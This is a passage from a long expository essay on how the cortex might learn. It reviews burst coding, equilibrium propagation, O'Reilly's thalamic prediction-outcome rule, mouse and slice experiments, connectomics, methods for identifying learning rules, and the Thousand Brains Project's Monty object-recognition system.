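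Burst theories add a way for a neuron to pass the error on. Strong input to the tuft makes the cell more likely to fire a burst, a rapid group of spikes, instead of a single spike. If each burst or single spike counts as one event, the number of events can carry the ordinary signal while the proportion that are bursts carries the teaching signal. Recently active synapses strengthen when the cell bursts more than usual and weaken when it bursts less.

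Suppose a cell normally bursts in 20 per cent of events. If it produces ten events, three of them bursts, the teaching signal is 3 − 0.2 × 10 = +1. With only one burst, it would be −1. The ordinary signal is ten events in both cases. The scheme requires some synapses to respond mainly to events and others mainly to bursts. It also does not solve the weight transport problem, because the feedback connections must still have suitable strengths.

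### Teaching signals in living mice

Until recently, these theories were very hard to test in animals because nobody knows how much any one neuron contributes to a natural skill, or therefore what its error should be. Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task* by designing a task in which they set each neuron's contribution.

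The researchers chose eight or ten layer 5 pyramidal cells in each mouse's retrosplenial cortex and divided them at random into two groups. Activity in the first group rotated a striped pattern on a screen towards a target angle, and activity in the second group rotated it away. If the pattern reached the target within 28 seconds, the mouse received sugar water. The researchers set the target so that the mouse's activity before training would have reached it about half the time. Six mice trained for two weeks and improved, mainly by reducing activity in the second group.

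Meanwhile, a microscope recorded calcium fluorescence at two heights on each cell's main dendrite, one near the cell body and one just below the tuft. The two signals usually rose together. The researchers fitted a line that predicted the upper signal from the lower one, then checked whether the upper signal was larger or smaller than predicted.

When the mouse was getting closer to the target, the upper signals were relatively large in the first group and relatively small in the second, and the pattern reversed when it was moving away. All six mice showed this, and it held when the researchers considered only neurons whose cell bodies were equally active in both situations. A single broadcast error would have affected both groups in the same way.

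The signals were weak. Using the activity of all the recorded neurons, a program could predict whether a trial was about to succeed with 57 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. But the signals seemed to matter for learning. In other mice, the researchers used light to activate inhibitory cells in layer 1 that act on the tufts, which abolished the difference between the groups and disrupted learning. The light also made the layer 5 cells active less often, so the loss of the teaching signals may not be the only reason learning suffered.

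The study, published in *Nature* in February 2026, is the best evidence so far that cortical neurons receive individual teaching signals. In the McGovern Institute's *Neurons receive precisely tailored teaching signals as we learn*, Mark Harnett, who led the study, contrasts these signals with dopamine, which sends the same signal to large groups of neurons.

The finding by Francioni and colleagues is much weaker evidence for backpropagation in particular. The signals tracked whether the error was growing or shrinking, not how large it was. Francioni and colleagues note that the signals could also fit target propagation, in which feedback gives each neuron a target activity instead of an error. The researchers did not measure synapses, so the signals might affect a neuron's activity at that moment without changing its connections. They also don't know where the signals come from, or whether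 errors pass from one cortical area to the next, the step that makes backpropagation powerful.

### Equilibrium methods

The same cells can carry both activity and error if they do so at different times. Equilibrium propagation, which Benjamin Scellier and Yoshua Bengio published in 2017, uses a network with connections in both directions. The network settles with only its input fixed. A weak nudge then pushes the output towards the right answer, and the network settles again. Each weight changes by

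Δw = (learning rate / nudge strength) × (product of the two units' activities after the nudge − their product before it).

As the nudge gets weaker, these changes approach the exact gradient, the direction in weight space that reduces the error fastest. Kerjan and colleagues used this method to train a predictive coding network on ImageNet.

The equation avoids separate error cells, but it still has the weight transport problem because it assumes that the weights are the same in both directions. The network also needs time to settle twice. The synapse has to learn from the second state and unlearn from the first, which seems to require a signal indicating which state the network is in. Whittington and Bogacz say it is unclear whether the brain has such a signal, though a regular rhythm of brain activity might provide one.

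### O'Reilly's prediction and outcome

In O'Reilly's theory, set out in June 2026, the thalamus supplies both states in a fixed order. Two parts of it are involved: the pulvinar, which works with the back of the cortex, and the mediodorsal nucleus, which works with the front. Cells there receive many ordinary connections from layer 6 of higher areas, which together produce a prediction. They also receive a few exceptionally strong connections from layer 5 cells in lower areas, which fire in bursts every 100 to 200 milliseconds and are otherwise quiet. Each burst overrides the prediction with a copy of what happened.

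A full cycle takes about 200 milliseconds. For roughly the first 100 milliseconds, the thalamus holds a prediction of what the lower area is about to do. For the rest, it holds the outcome. The thalamic cells send both states back to the cortex without subtracting one from the other, and the change between them spreads through the cortex's two-way connections. The error is therefore the change in each neuron's activity, and no separate cells represent it.

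The rule for each synapse is

ΔW = learning rate × (x⁺y⁺ − x⁻y⁻),

where x is the activity of the sending neuron, y is the activity of the receiving neuron, minus marks the prediction and plus marks the outcome.

Suppose an input connects to a hidden unit with a weight of 0.6, and the hidden unit and the output connect in both directions, each with a weight of 0.5. The input stays at 1. The network first settles on an output of 0.4, and then the outcome turns out to be 0.8.

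| | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Hidden unit | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Output | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The hidden unit rises by 0.2 because the output has risen by 0.4 and the feedback weight is 0.5. That is also its share of the error according to the chain rule. Before the learning rate, the changes are:

- Input to hidden unit: 1 × 1.0 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.20
- Hidden unit to output: 1.0 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.48

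Backpropagation in a one-way network with the same activities would also give 0.20 for the first connection, but only 0.32 for the second. The second values differ because that connection works in both directions here, so it affects the hidden unit as well as the output. With a learning rate of 0.1, the network's next prediction is 0.49, closer to the outcome of 0.8.

The theory also faces the weight transport problem, because feedback carries the right error only if the weights in the two directions roughly agree. The learning rule partly solves this. It stays the same when x and y are swapped, so both synapses in a two-way pair receive the same change, as the Kolen–Pollack method requires. If the weights also decay, those in the two directions will come to match, but only where connections exist in both directions.

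### Two competing kinases

A synapse would also have to compute the difference between the two states. O'Reilly suggests that two kinases, enzymes that switch other proteins on or off, do this by competing. CaMKII strengthens the synapse and DAPK1 weakens it. Both respond to calmodulin, a protein that calcium activates when the neurons on either side of the synapse are active. If CaMKII responds faster, its level will mostly reflect the recent outcome, while DAPK1's will still partly reflect the earlier prediction. Subtracting DAPK1's level from CaMKII's then gives an estimate of the change from prediction to outcome.

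A neuron's firing rate could be tracked with two running averages, a fast one with a time constant of 40 milliseconds and a slow one with a time constant of 100 milliseconds. If both have settled at 25 spikes a second (25 Hz) and the rate jumps to 50 Hz, then after 100 milliseconds the fast average is 47.9 Hz and the slow one is 40.8 Hz. The fast average minus the slow one is +7.1 Hz, so the synapse strengthens. A drop from 50 to 25 Hz gives −7.1 Hz after the same interval, and a steady rate gives zero.

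The fast average also rises above the slow one when activity starts from silence. In the same example, 200 milliseconds of activity at a constant 50 Hz after a long pause produces a difference of +6.4, compared with +10.4 for 100 milliseconds at 25 Hz followed by 100 at 50 Hz. Real kinases would need further adjustment to leave the synapse unchanged at a constant rate. A similar problem occurs at the end of each cycle, when activity moves from the outcome to the next prediction. If synapses kept learning then, they would undo some of what they had just learned, so the theory still seems to need something that controls when they learn.

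Nobody has yet measured the predicted difference in speed. A finding that DAPK1 responds as fast as CaMKII would rule out this version of the proposal.

### The test in brain slices

Jang, Flores and two colleagues, including O'Reilly, tested the rule itself in *Synaptic Plasticity as a Function of the Temporal Derivative* (2026). They kept slices of mouse hippocampus alive in a dish and stimulated the fibres leading to a neuron while injecting current into it. Each 200-millisecond trial had two halves, and each half paired either 25 Hz stimulation with a low current or 50 Hz stimulation with a high current. They repeated the chosen pattern ten times with 400-millisecond gaps, then measured the neuron's response to a test pulse.

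In the table, an activity of 0.5 stands for 25 Hz and 1 for 50 Hz. The response 30 to 35 minutes after stimulation is given as a multiple of the response before it.

| First half, then second half | Change the rule predicts | Response afterwards | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 Hz, then 50 Hz | +0.75 | 1.42 ± 0.15 | 12 |
| 50 Hz, then 25 Hz | −0.75 | 0.73 ± 0.10 | 18 |
| 25 Hz throughout | 0 | 1.12 ± 0.15 | 12 |
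| 50 Hz throughout | 0 | 1.09 ± 0.08 | 11 |

The two changing patterns contained the same total stimulation, so their opposite effects are hard to explain with a standard Hebbian rule, which strengthens synapses according to how active both neurons are together. Such a rule would also predict the greatest strengthening at a constant 50 Hz, but Jang and colleagues found no significant change there.

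The difference between the effects of rising and falling activity is convincing, at nearly four standard errors. The evidence that rising activity has a different effect from constant activity is weaker. The rising pattern strengthened synapses by only 0.30 more than a constant 25 Hz did, about 1.4 standard errors, so chance could easily explain that difference. Testing more neurons would settle whether it is real.

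The experiment also left out the case that matters most for credit assignment, in which only the receiving neuron's activity changes. Jang and colleagues always changed the activity of both neurons together. In the worked example, the input stayed constant while the hidden unit changed, so the synapse between them had to learn from the hidden unit's change alone.

A slice has no thalamus to produce predictions and outcomes, and no task to learn. The experimenters imposed the activity, so the results can't show that such patterns occur in a living brain or that the synaptic changes reduce errors. The tissue came from the hippocampus of mice 16 to 18 days old, not from the neocortex. O'Reilly expects the same rule in both regions, but confirming this would require repeating the test in cortical tissue.

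O'Reilly doesn't think his rule is the only one. Some cells in the hippocampus and in layer 5 of the cortex can learn very quickly when a long-lasting voltage signal in their outer branches changes synapses that were active up to several seconds earlier. O'Reilly proposes that this lets output cells adapt to immediate needs, while slower learning from errors builds the knowledge they draw on. Francioni and colleagues found their teaching signals in layer 5 cells, so the signals could belong to this fast process. Their study therefore supports the general idea of individual teaching signals, but it doesn't favor O'Reilly's rule over competing ones.

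### Performance on large tasks

O'Reilly has built his theory into Axon, a simulation framework described in detail on his website, Computational Cognitive Neuroscience. Its neurons communicate in spikes and excite one another in both directions, while inhibition keeps activity from growing out of control. Slow electrical channels keep activity steady enough for a synapse to compare two states 100 milliseconds apart.

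According to its release notes, Axon learned to sort computer-generated images of three-dimensional objects. This is a real achievement for a network of spiking neurons, but far short of what today's large models can do. The project now focuses on how rodents choose and pursue goals, and O'Reilly's group plans to move on to monkeys and then people. Axon's own results therefore don't yet meet O'Reilly's computational test, which requires a learning method to have proved powerful enough in practice. Axon passes only if it can be credited with the success of ordinary backpropagation, which it approximates.

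Other brain-plausible rules have also worked mainly on small tasks. Random feedback matches backpropagation on handwritten digits but falls behind in deeper networks. In *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics*, Scardecchia (2025) trained networks with a local rule that is not designed to approximate gradients. The networks learned a harder version of the digits task, but Scardecchia leaves larger benchmarks to future work. The closest result to a large-scale success is the one on ImageNet with equilibrium propagation and predictive coding.

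### Whether only backpropagation will do

O'Reilly's strongest reason for thinking that the cortex uses something close to backpropagation is that no alternative algorithm scales. The argument works well against simple Hebbian learning, which can pick out inputs that occur together but cannot coordinate many layers to reduce a shared error.

The argument that only backpropagation scales works less well as a general rule, because engineers have spent decades matching chips, software and network designs to backpropagation. A method that needs a network to settle is at a disadvantage on that equipment, as the slow ImageNet training shows. The cortex also achieves human-level learning, so if it uses some other rule, that rule scales too. Assuming that only backpropagation scales therefore comes close to assuming that the cortex uses it.

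The argument does challenge the graphical-model view, because no graphical model of the cortex has learned anything like as much as an LLM. But the two aren't exclusive alternatives, because gradient descent can train graphical models too. In the earlier example of the smudged letter, counting fractional cases lowered the probability that an E has a bottom bar from 0.9 to 0.893. The gradient can use the same fractions:

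0.535 / 0.9 − 0.139 / 0.1 = −0.8

This is how fast the logarithm of the image's probability changes as the probability of a bar rises. It is negative, so gradient learning would also lower the probability of a bar. A learning rate of 0.01 would bring it to 0.892, almost the same answer. The gradient can be computed entirely from the messages already used to infer the letter.

O'Reilly's learning rule descends from the Boltzmann machine of 1985, a probabilistic graphical model that learns from the difference between its activity with and without the right answer. His network also settles on an interpretation by combining evidence from lower layers with expectations from higher ones, much as George's does. The cortex could therefore represent the world as a graphical model and learn the links by something close to backpropagation.

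The two theories still differ on what particular circuits do. In George's theory, the route from layer 5 through the thalamus removes support from losing explanations of an image, whereas in O'Reilly's it delivers the outcome that the cortex learns from. If experimenters could block that route only during the outcome half of each cycle, O'Reilly's theory predicts that an animal would stop learning new patterns but still recognise familiar ones. George's predicts that the animal would have trouble with cluttered or ambiguous images, even when it had nothing new to learn.

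## What brain measurements can reveal about the learning rule

Until someone blocks that route through the thalamus at the right moments, we have to choose between theories using data that neuroscientists mostly collected for other purposes. Even O'Reilly, who is confident that the cortex approximates backpropagation, says that finding out how it does so will take many more experiments. Four kinds of measurement are relevant to the choice.

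| Measurement | What it gives | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring diagram | Which neurons connect, and where | How the connections changed, and what the neurons were doing at the time |
| Activity recording | When many neurons fire, sometimes over weeks of learning | The synapses |
| Plasticity experiment | How a synapse changes after a controlled pattern of activity | Whether that pattern occurs naturally and improves behaviour |
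| Brain-computer interface | How activity changes when the experimenter sets each neuron's contribution to a task | The synapses, and whether natural skills are learned in the same way |

Plasticity experiments, such as the one Jang and colleagues ran on brain slices, test a rule most directly, but their results may not apply to every synapse, even on the same cell. *Formation of structural attractors in neuromorphic systems* (2026) cites a *Science* paper from Komiyama's group that, according to its title, found distinct rules in different parts of a neuron's dendrites during learning in living animals.

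### A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex

In 1979 Crick wrote that it was no use asking for things like the exact wiring diagram of a cubic millimetre of brain and the firing of all its neurons. The MICrONS project has come close to producing both, using a single mouse. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes how.

The researchers showed videos to the mouse while it stood or walked on a treadmill, and recorded the activity of about 76,000 excitatory neurons in primary visual cortex and three higher visual areas. They then removed that 1.3 by 0.87 by 0.82 mm piece of cortex and cut it into nearly 28,000 slices. Five electron microscopes imaged the slices over about six months, and neural networks traced the cells from one image to the next. The reconstruction contains more than 200,000 cells and 524 million synapses.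 One excitatory axon runs almost 19 mm and makes 2,483 synapses.

The program found 89 per cent of the synapses in test samples, and 96 per cent of those it reported were real. It had more trouble following thin axons over long distances. By the time of the release, people had worked on 1,433 axons. An axon can need 100 to 1,000 corrections, and a full-time proofreader makes 400 to 600 a week. At that rate, correcting the axons of the other 82,600 or so separately traced neurons would take one person roughly 300 to 3,000 years. Software had already made more than 164,000 corrections of other kinds, so the actual time will probably be far shorter.

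Excitatory neurons tend to connect to neurons that respond to similar things. *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* reports that this holds across layers and areas. But almost every candidate algorithm could produce this pattern. Hebbian learning strengthens connections between cells that are active together, and George's model links edges that form a contour. Genes could contribute too, since neurons descended from the same parent cell tend to prefer edges at the same angle.

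Different learning rules can produce the same change in a synapse. Suppose a synapse started with a strength of 0.5 and the diagram shows that it is now 0.6. With a learning rate of 0.1, a Hebbian rule could have produced the change in one moment when both neurons had an activity of 1. O'Reilly's rule could have produced it in one cycle if both activities rose from 0 to 1 between prediction and outcome. Backpropagation could have produced it from one example with an input of 1 and an error of 1. To tell these possibilities apart, a researcher would need to know what the neurons were doing when the synapse changed. Electron microscopy can't show this because it requires dead, sliced tissue and so measures each synapse only once. The MICrONS mouse also wasn't learning a task.

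A wiring diagram is more useful for ruling theories out. Standard predictive coding requires error cells paired with the cells they check, and the Kolen–Pollack method requires connections in both directions. George and Hawkins predicted that feedback fibres connect to one class of cells in the upper layers but not to another. Researchers can look for all three patterns in the MICrONS data as proofreading continues. But the imaged volume doesn't include the thalamus, where George's and O'Reilly's theories differ most.

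Even a good wiring diagram may not settle a question simpler than learning. Two models of how neurons detect motion had competed for over half a century when researchers published the wiring of a motion-detecting circuit in the fruit fly in 2017. The diagram showed which synapses excite and which inhibit, but it did not resolve the dispute, according to a history of neuroscience that Byrnes quotes.

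### Recordings from brains that have already learned

Recordings of brain activity have also become much larger. A group of 22 laboratories recorded more than 600,000 neurons in 279 regions of 139 mice that turned a small wheel to centre a circle on a screen, according to *Ανατροπή στη νευροεπιστήμη* (2026), a report in the Greek newspaper Ta Nea. Activity related to the decision appeared throughout the brain, including in regions that researchers had associated only with movement. This makes the search for a learning rule harder, because the synapses that changed when the mice learned the task could be in any of many regions.

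Another approach is to train artificial networks by different rules and see which network ends up most like a brain. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compared networks of the same design trained by backpropagation, random feedback, predictive coding and a rule based on the relative timing of spikes. It also included an untrained network with random weights. The untrained network matched human primary visual cortex better than the one trained by backpropagation.

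A second study, *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (2026), found that training with correct answers reduced the match to early visual cortex under every rule. Backpropagation reduced it most, and predictive coding and spike timing reduced it less. This is weak evidence against backpropagation, because a rule that changes the network very little would also score well. The comparison is a poor measure of how a brain learns if a network that has learned nothing can do best.

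Data from adult animals may be the wrong kind for identifying the learning rule. *Identifying Learning Rules From Neural Network Observables* (Nayebi, Srivastava and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier attempt with monkeys passively viewing pictures. The researchers could not use the average activity of neurons in a high visual area to tell many classes of learning rule apart, even when they assumed a fixed network design.

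### Identifying the rule in simulated networks

Nayebi and colleagues therefore asked what an experimenter would need to measure during learning. They trained 1,056 artificial networks on tasks such as recognising photographs and spoken words. Each network used one of four rules: two versions of backpropagation that set the step size differently, feedback alignment with random weights, or a method that learns its feedback weights. At 21 points in training, the researchers summarised each layer's weights, its activity and how strongly its output responded to its input. They then trained a classifier to identify the rule from these summaries.

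The best classifier almost always identified the right learning rule for networks it had not seen, whereas guessing would have been right 25 per cent of the time. When classifiers made mistakes, they tended to mix up the two versions of backpropagation. The best one also did well on network designs missing from its training.

The study found that measurements spread over the whole course of learning were more useful than the same number taken close together. In a harder test, the classifier had to distinguish only the two rules that were not backpropagation, using noisy measurements from a small part of the network. Its accuracy fell less when it used activity from several hundred units than when it used the weights. Neuroscientists can already record that many neurons, so they may be able to learn something about the rule without measuring any synapses.

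The classifier would be hard to apply to a real animal. Portes, Schmid and Murray (2022) point out in *Distinguishing Learning Rules with Brain Machine Interfaces* that it learned from networks whose rule was already known, and nobody has a brain with a known rule to train it on. It can also only choose among four rules, so it would mislabel a mouse that used any other, including predictive coding or O'Reilly's rule. Its accuracy fell most when it moved from networks that learned from labels to networks that learned without them, or from deep networks to shallow ones. That drop is a serious problem because nobody knows what error the cortex is reducing.

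Lim and colleagues (2015) inferred a learning rule from real recordings of how neurons in monkeys responded to new and familiar pictures. But they assumed from the start that the rule was Hebbian and estimated only its settings, so their result isn't evidence against other kinds of rule.

### Changing what a neuron does

Portes and colleagues propose using a brain-computer interface, in which a decoder turns the activity of recorded neurons into cursor movement. The experimenter chooses the decoder and therefore knows each neuron's true contribution to the movement. After the animal has learned to use one decoder, the experimenter switches to another.

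Suppose two neurons control how far a cursor moves to the right. Under the old decoder, the first neuron moves it by 1 unit and the second has no effect. Under the new one, they move it by 0.6 and 0.8 units. The cursor now stops short of its target. If the brain sends errors back through connections that still reflect the old decoder, it will raise only the first neuron's activity. This helps, but less than it could. If the brain instead tries random variations in their activity and keeps those that bring more reward, it will on average raise the two neurons' activity in the ratio 0.6 to 0.8.

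Suppose the first neuron's activity rises by 0.9 and the second's by 0.2. This change has a similarity of 0.98 to the first prediction and 0.76 to the second, where 1 means the same direction, so the brain was probably using an outdated model of what each neuron does.

Portes and colleagues applied a more elaborate version of this comparison to simulated networks that moved a cursor to one of four targets. Because activity in these networks changes from moment to moment, they compared changes in how each pattern of activity led to the next. They tested whether the observed change was more similar to one rule's prediction than to the other's, and under favourable conditions it was more similar to the correct rule's prediction. They don't report what percentage of identifications were correct.

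The method can fail in several known ways. If the brain quickly updates its model of the decoder, the two predictions become the same. Strong visual feedback from the cursor made trial-and-error learning look like learning from errors. The method could not reliably recognise learning from errors when the random variation in the neurons was confined to a few patterns. It also assumes that learning happens only in the connections among the recorded neurons, but in a real animal the cerebellum and basal ganglia probably learn too.

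Even if the test works, it would not distinguish between random feedback, dendritic error signals, predictive coding and O'Reilly's theory, because all of them send errors back through connections. Portes and colleagues suggest that the approach could also separate rules with different biases, which is needed to choose among these theories.

Francioni and colleagues found teaching signals in mice that differ with a neuron's role in the task, which simple trial and error would not require. A natural next step could be to swap the roles of the two groups of neurons after training. If the signals still matched the old roles for a while, that would be good evidence that the mouse had learned a model of what each neuron contributes, and the time they took to change would show how fast it updates the model.

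### A microprocessor and a lobster's stomach

Some researchers doubt that better data will be enough. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested the standard methods of neuroscience on a machine that people already understand. They simulated a 1970s chip with about 3,500 transistors while it ran three video games. They knew every connection and could record every transistor without noise.

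Disabling the transistors one at a time showed that some were essential for *Donkey Kong* but not for the other two games. These transistors did simple general jobs, such as part of an addition, that the other games happened not to depend on, but a neuroscientist might have concluded that they were specialised for *Donkey Kong*. The other methods also found real patterns in the data but did not reveal how the chip processes information.

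The experiment is strong evidence against inferring a region's function from the damage that follows its loss. It is less informative about learning, because the chip doesn't learn. The games were in the software, and someone who studied only the running chip would have trouble separating the program from the machine. Neuroscientists have the same trouble when they study a trained cortex. Jonas and Kording's methods also didn't use any prior knowledge of what a computer does, whereas an engineer who knew about adders and registers could have looked for them.

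The stomatogastric ganglion, a stomach circuit of about thirty neurons, is a more worrying case because it is living tissue. Allen Selverston asked in 1980 whether such circuits could be understood at all, and Eve Marder's group has worked on this one for decades. The same neuron can behave very differently in different animals and can change its chemical make-up over time, so a researcher who explained the rhythm in one lobster might have to start again with another.

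In 1996 Adrian Thompson used an evolution-like search to configure a reprogrammable chip. The resulting circuit did its job with only 37 logic gates, apparently too few. It used them in strange ways that relied on electrical side effects, and it ran differently on supposedly identical chips. Byrnes cites this result in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain* and expects evolution to have exploited the side effects of neurons in the same way, since neurons have far more of them than transistors do.

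### Whether the reply carries over to learning

Byrnes replies that an engineer needs only the useful function of such a circuit, which for the ganglion takes one line of code. He also predicts that the principles of human intelligence will be easier to find than those of a worm with 100 neurons, because researchers know what function they are looking for in intelligence, whereas any quirk of the worm might matter in some rare situation. A commenter objected that he was using "principles" to mean the algorithm in people but every molecular detail in the worm. Byrnes largely conceded this in a later clarification, saying that it is feasible to work out how a nervous system produces a particular set of behaviours, but not to work out everything it evolved to do.

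The reply is right that running a learning rule doesn't require simulating calcium channels, just as reproducing the ganglion's rhythm doesn't require simulating a lobster. But the ganglion is an easy case because its useful function is visible in its output. A biologist can record the output, see that it goes up and down, and write code that does the same. The cortex's output is behaviour, which depends on years of experience as well as on the learning algorithm.

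Byrnes describes the cortex's function as learning patterns, building a predictive model, and using the model to choose actions that bring reward. But this is a goal, which can be much easier to state than to achieve. Knowing the aim of chess, for example, doesn't help anyone write a program that plays well. Byrnes says the cortex does its job partly by techniques "we already understand, and others we don't", and an engineer would need to find the others.

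A weaker version of his argument still holds. If a feature of the cortex improves learning, there should be a reason we can understand, and it should also apply to a computer program. An engineer can therefore treat neuroscience as a source of suggestions, code them, and keep whatever learns well. This is much easier than proving which rule the brain uses. Two rules that learn equally well would be equally good for the engineer, even if the cortex used only one of them. Byrnes thinks the most useful work comes from people who know neuroscience, psychology, and what good algorithms look like, and who search for places where the three fit together.

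The approach depends on tests that are hard enough to tell the learning rules apart. On handwritten digits, backpropagation, random feedback and predictive coding all do about equally well. On harder problems the differences are real, but they also reflect how much work people have put into each method.

### A decade of large-scale neuroscience

The pace of neuroscience therefore matters mainly for the suggestions it supplies. *The Future of the Brain, past and present* (Mineault, 2026) compares the last decade with the forecasts in a 2014 book of essays. The Allen Institute delivered the atlases it had planned of the brain's cell types, connections and responses. The Human Brain Project, a ten-year, billion-euro effort, had promised large simulations of rodent and human brains. It removed its leader, Henry Markram, in 2015 and turned partly to building databases and software. A reviewer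 of one of its recent papers said that a much smaller part of the model could probably have produced the same results.

Mineault concludes that a detailed plan with a budget and an organisation behind it can usually achieve its goal. He also finds that tools for analysing the data have changed little, with one conspicuous exception. This record is mixed for anyone seeking a learning rule. A catalogue of cells has a clear endpoint, and researchers can organise hundreds of people to reach it, but nobody has a comparable plan for finding an algorithm.

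AI is helping researchers predict what neurons will do. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* describes a network trained on the MICrONS mouse's responses to videos. Researchers also used the network to relate the function of the mouse's neurons to their structure. Such a network may be as hard to understand as the brain tissue it models. Wang argues that these models still have to go from predicting neural activity to explaining the mechanism behind it. In *From Pixels to Minds*, Jain and Lichtman (2026) suggest instead that AI may change what counts as understanding a brain.

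Benjamin Cowley and colleagues made progress on this problem in a study published in *Nature* in February 2026. They recorded neurons in the visual cortex of macaques looking at natural images, and trained large networks that predicted the responses more than 30 per cent better than competing models. They then compressed a network to about a thousandth of its size, according to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory (2026), where Cowley works. The compressed network was small enough to email, and the researchers could examine how it worked. Its model neurons began with similar simple features, such as edges and colours, and combined them in different ways. One group in V4, a mid-level visual area, responded strongly to dots.

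This is the best recent evidence for Byrnes's view that a cortical neuron can do something fairly simple by complicated means. But the compact models describe what an adult monkey's neurons compute after learning, not how they came to prefer dots, and many learning rules could have produced the same preference. To get a compact model of learning, researchers would have to follow the same neurons while an animal learns a skill, preferably one where they know what each neuron contributes.

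Such experiments are feasible but slow and expensive. MICrONS took half a decade, according to The Transmitter. The BRAIN Initiative is the main American programme for this kind of work. Its director, John Ngai, said in KNKX's *We finally know enough about how the brain breaks* (2026) that he was "shocked at how far we've come" in 10 or 12 years. But the Stanford Emerging Technology Review reports that the programme's budget fell from $680 million to $402 million in 2024. An engineer with a candidate algorithm can test it on a computer without waiting for these experiments.

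## Systems built from theories of the cortex

Several groups have built working programs from theories of the cortex, and investors and donors have committed more than $1.5 billion to new attempts. A reasonable way to judge each program is by what it does that current deep networks don't, and at what scale.

### From a hierarchy to a thousand brains

Since the 2000s, Jeff Hawkins has been building programs based on theories of the cortex. His first was Hierarchical Temporal Memory, which he developed with Dileep George at Hawkins's company, Numenta. Units at the bottom of its hierarchy represented fragments of objects, such as corners, and only units near the top represented whole objects.

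Hawkins later gave up this division of labour. In his Thousand Brains theory, every cortical column learns whole objects. A column receives signals from only a small patch of skin or retina, but as the finger or eye moves, the column records each sensation and its location on the object. To do this it needs a reference frame, a coordinate system attached to the object, in which the handle of a mug keeps the same position when the mug turns. Thousands of columns model the same mug at once and settle on a shared interpretation by "voting" through their sideways connections.

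Anatomy gives the theory some support, because every part of the cortex apparently sends signals to regions that control movement. But Hawkins and George had already explained those signals differently in 2009, as a way for the animal to act on its best overall estimate. The theory also has to assume that every column contains cells similar to grid cells, which fire in a regular pattern as an animal moves around a room. Researchers discovered grid cells in the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus. The theory's boldest claim is that people use reference frames even to think about mathematics and society.

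### How Monty recognises an object

Monty, named after Mountcastle, is the first program built on the theory. Viviane Clay, Niels Leadholm and Hawkins set out the design in *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024). Monty models each column as a "learning module", without simulating neurons. All the modules exchange messages in one format: a location, an orientation and optional features such as colour. A module for touch could therefore vote with a module for vision, although the group hasn't yet demonstrated this.

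Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025), in *Thousand-Brains Systems*, tested Monty on 77 household objects in a simulator. A virtual camera takes a 64-by-64-pixel close-up with depth data. From this, Monty calculates the location, surface orientation, curvature and colour of the single point at the centre.

During training, Monty is also given the object's name and orientation. It stores the point at the right place in the object's reference frame. When the camera moves, the module adds the movement to its previous location and stores another point. The finished model is a cloud of points, each with an orientation and colour.

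A module recognises an object using hypotheses. Each consists of an object, a rotation, a location on the object and a score for the evidence so far. Suppose the object is a cereal box 20 cm wide and 30 cm tall, and the camera starts at the centre of the front. A flat surface looks the same whichever way up it is, so the module has hypotheses for both an upright box and one lying on its side. The camera then moves 12 cm to the right.

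- If the box is upright, its edge is only 10 cm from the centre, so the camera should now be looking past it.
- If the box is on its side, the edge is 15 cm from the centre, so the camera should still see flat cardboard.

The camera detects cardboard, so the second hypothesis gains evidence and the first loses it. In practice, the module also has to evaluate hypotheses about other objects and starting points, and there can be thousands in total. A surface that faces the wrong way lowers a hypothesis's score, but the wrong colour doesn't, because the designers wanted shape to matter more. Monty stops when one hypothesis is far enough ahead of the rest, or after a maximum number of steps, such as 500. If several rotations of the same object remain tied, it reports that the object is symmetrical.

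With two cameras 12 cm apart, Monty could determine whether the box is upright or on its side by voting instead of moving. The first camera's module sends the second's module the location on the box where it should be under each hypothesis. If the first camera is pointed at the centre of an upright box, the second should be pointed at empty space. The second camera detects cardboard, so the vote favours the box being on its side.

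Monty can also choose where to look next. When two objects are nearly tied as the best match, it lines up their models and finds the point on the leading model that is farthest from the other model. If a mug is leading and a soup can is second, this point is on the mug's handle. The simulated camera then jumps straight there, whereas a robot would have to plan a path.

Monty's method closely resembles particle filtering, which robots use to work out where they are in a building. Lee and Mumford suggested in 2003 that the visual cortex might use particle filtering. Monty's success is therefore good evidence that a known method works for recognising objects by moving a sensor over them, but weak evidence that cortical columns use it.

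### Monty's results

Monty learned each object from 14 directions, matching the faces and corners of a cube. The tests then became progressively harder:

| Test | Objects named correctly | Median error in rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar rotations | 98.6% | 0° |
| Familiar rotations, noisy sensors | 95.1% | 3° |
| New rotations | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| New rotations, noisy sensors | 88.1% | 6° |
| The same, with every object coloured blue | 73.1% | 7° |

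The rotation errors are reported only for objects that Monty identified correctly. The result for blue objects is impressive because many are boxes and cans that differ mainly in their printing, and Monty had learned them only in their original colours.

With voting, Monty needed far fewer steps and was about as accurate. Choosing where to look helped less. In a version whose finger-like sensor already followed the object's curves, this raised accuracy from 95.6 to 96.4 per cent and cut the median number of steps from 30 to 28.

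### Which comparisons are fair

Leadholm and colleagues compared Monty with vision transformers, which take in a whole image at once. They kept Monty's camera in one place so that it couldn't look behind the objects, and they tuned the transformers carefully. After learning one view of each object, Monty correctly named about 50 per cent of the objects in new rotations, compared with about 30 per cent for a transformer trained from scratch on the same views. After eight views Monty reached 88 per cent, though its estimates of rotation were still wrong by 46 degrees on average. A transformer pretrained on 14 million photographs named objects about as well as Monty but was worse at judging rotation.

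Monty outperforms the transformer trained from scratch partly because its programmers built in three-dimensional space, rigid objects and the rules for rotating them. The transformer had to learn all this from at most 1,078 images, without the altered copies that engineers usually add to a small training set. The pretrained transformer's earlier training included no depth data. A better comparison would be with a deep network designed to work out the position and rotation of objects from depth images.

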